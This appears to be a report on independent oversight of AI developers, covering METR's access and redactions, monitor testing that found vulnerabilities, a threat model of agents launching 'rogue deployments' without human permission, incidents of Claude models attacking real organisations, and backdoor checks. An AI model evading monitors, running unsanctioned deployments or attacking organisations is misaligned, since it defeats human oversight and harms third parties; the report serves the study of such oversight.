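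The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even if every sentence in a public report is true, leaving out evidence can mislead readers in the same way as losing the worst transcripts. For example, a public report might describe ten incidents, nine of which the monitors caught, and omit five others, of which they caught one. A public reader would estimate that the monitors catch 90% of incidents, while a reviewer who saw all fifteen would estimate 67%.

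### The developer's say over the published review

The terms on which METR may publish have changed several times. Two of its 2026 publications involved more access than the reviews above. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

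| Publication | What METR received | What the developer could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 review | Internal documents, checklist answers and an interview | Review the text before publication | Anthropic changed nothing |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | Internal models with their raw reasoning, and other non-public information | Redact its own information, or leave silently | Only redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
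| October 2026 review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions |
| November 2026 assessment | Extensive non-public data | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

A review without redactions isn't necessarily more open than one with them. The October review had narrow access and was published in full, perhaps because it contained little that Anthropic wanted to hide. The November assessment had much deeper access, but Anthropic removed most of its best evidence from the public version, saying that the confidential information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

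That table shows readers roughly how much is missing, but they can't reassess the evidence themselves. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Another expert might weigh the evidence differently, but only METR and Anthropic can see it.

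### What four companies shared

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust.

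METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report itself, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw without public notice before approving its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether only four companies took part or a fifth left after reading its private report. If companies with bad results are more likely to withdraw, a report like this will make the industry look safer than it is.

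METR openly acknowledges other compromises. Its work relies on good relationships with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices looks reasonable, but together they probably make the public version somewhat more favorable to the companies than the private ones.

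METR could run its own tests on the models it received, but testing a model can't establish that the company has no stronger one. Descriptions of internal monitoring are also hard to confirm from outside unless reviewers test the monitors themselves, which METR has begun to do. According to its list of updates, one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, and in October it published the results of a similar exercise with Redwood Research at OpenAI. Testers found new vulnerabilities in both cases, which is a reason not to take such descriptions on trust.

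### Reviewers inside the building

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

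This kind of access could help most with faithful logging, because reviewers who can search the records themselves don't have to rely on the developer's selection. METR had to rely on that selection during its first visits to OpenAI. Reviewers on site can also ask the engineer who ran a test which checkpoint it used. But they still read everything through the company's own systems, and they can't find records that were never kept.

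Even a request for records can be useful. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the transcripts behind the fourth while gathering material for METR. As of early November 2026, METR's list of updates contained no report on these incidents, but the list is incomplete, since it omits the investigation at OpenAI.

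Giving a few reviewers deeper access doesn't let other experts examine the evidence themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Financial auditors can verify a company's accounts because there are settled rules for what accounts must contain. Cotra points out that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Cotra sees a role for outside auditors but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support.

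Anthropic answers that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are fair, but they don't apply to most of what readers need to judge the five premises. A developer could publish the hash of the checkpoint it tested, how many runs it started and how many it scored, and whether customers get the same system prompt, without helping a rival train a better model.

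### Graded access and levels of assurance

Much of the dispute about access is over how much is enough. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, proposes matching access to the kind of evaluation and the security risk. Its framework, set out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Google supported the project. The framework places grey-box access between black-box access, which shows only outputs, and white-box access, which it defines to include the architecture, training data and development documents as well as the weights. A grey-box evaluator gets a limited view inside the model, such as its activations (the internal values it computes for each input) or the scores it gives to possible next tokens.

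A black-box evaluator has to trust the developer about the weights and the servers. Grey-box access allows some checks for hidden behaviour, but the model's internal values come from the same servers, so a dishonest developer could supply them from another model. A white-box evaluator can hash the weights, scan them for backdoors and look for poison in the training data, but someone still has to show that customers get the same weights.

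Hurel and colleagues divide access more finely into six types, including access to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure, and rate each against seven security risks. The risks include model theft, model tampering, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. They propose technical, procedural and contractual safeguards, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, an evaluator might get only the access a test requires, and only for as long as the test lasts.

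This is a sensible way to negotiate access, and it should make refusals harder to justify, since a developer would have to name the risk that worries it. But it doesn't measure how much the resulting evidence depends on the developer's honesty, because a developer could grant deep access to the wrong checkpoint.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) addresses honesty more directly with four "AI assurance levels". They range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. At the lowest level, readers have to assume that the company answered honestly and didn't make things look better for the auditors. The top level is meant to remove that assumption, and reaching it would probably require secure hardware or other technical checks as well as more auditors. By this standard, a review based only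 on the developer's own risk report offers fairly low assurance, however good the reviewers are.

### Breaches at the reviewer

Developers have good reason to limit access, because every reviewer with a copy of something valuable is another target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In one of them, in March, attackers stole a key to public models and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of free credits from the model's developer. A researcher had put an app online from a personal server, and a fault had silently disabled its login. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use models heavily and produce strange errors.

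In May, attackers who may have wanted access to unreleased models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up credentials. At the time, METR had accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished results, which mistakenly contained some sensitive data about models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it or obtained any sensitive information. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and extended its logging.

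These incidents threatened secrecy more than accuracy. The exposed database route was read-only, so an intruder could have copied results through it but not changed them. A deeper breach could have let them do both, and a developer's rival or an AI agent might have reason to alter a reviewer's findings. Readers of an outside review therefore also have to trust the reviewer's servers and logs. For example, METR's assurance that nobody took sensitive data rests partly on its own access logs.

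Reviewers need to keep both their test questions and some conversations with employees secret from the company. An employee who doubts the official answers may speak only in confidence. The company could in principle read any notes kept on its laptops, so embedded reviewers need somewhere else to record such conversations.

Confidentiality can also weaken a review. In 2025, METR initially had to restrict Anthropic's draft to a small team, which was later allowed to share information about it with the rest of METR's core staff. Until then, fewer colleagues could look for mistakes.

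Reviewers' independence also has practical limits. Anthropic states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has other sources of money, which committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates. But only the developers can give METR access to their unreleased models, so it can't easily do without their cooperation.

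### Legal duties to disclose

The law gives regulators more information about test conditions than it gives the public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to document adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. Developers that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. In it, they must explain how they ran and scored their evaluations and what access they gave outside evaluators. They must also describe the versions of the model they offer and include the system prompt, which helps regulators check whether the tested and deployed systems match.

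Signatories must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples would reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If 7% of transcripts contained a false result, as in METR's investigation at OpenAI, five random transcripts would miss all of them about 70% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the developer draws them from its own logs, so the samples are no more accurate than the logs. The public may get only a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information.

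California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators may later be able to check whether a redaction was justified.
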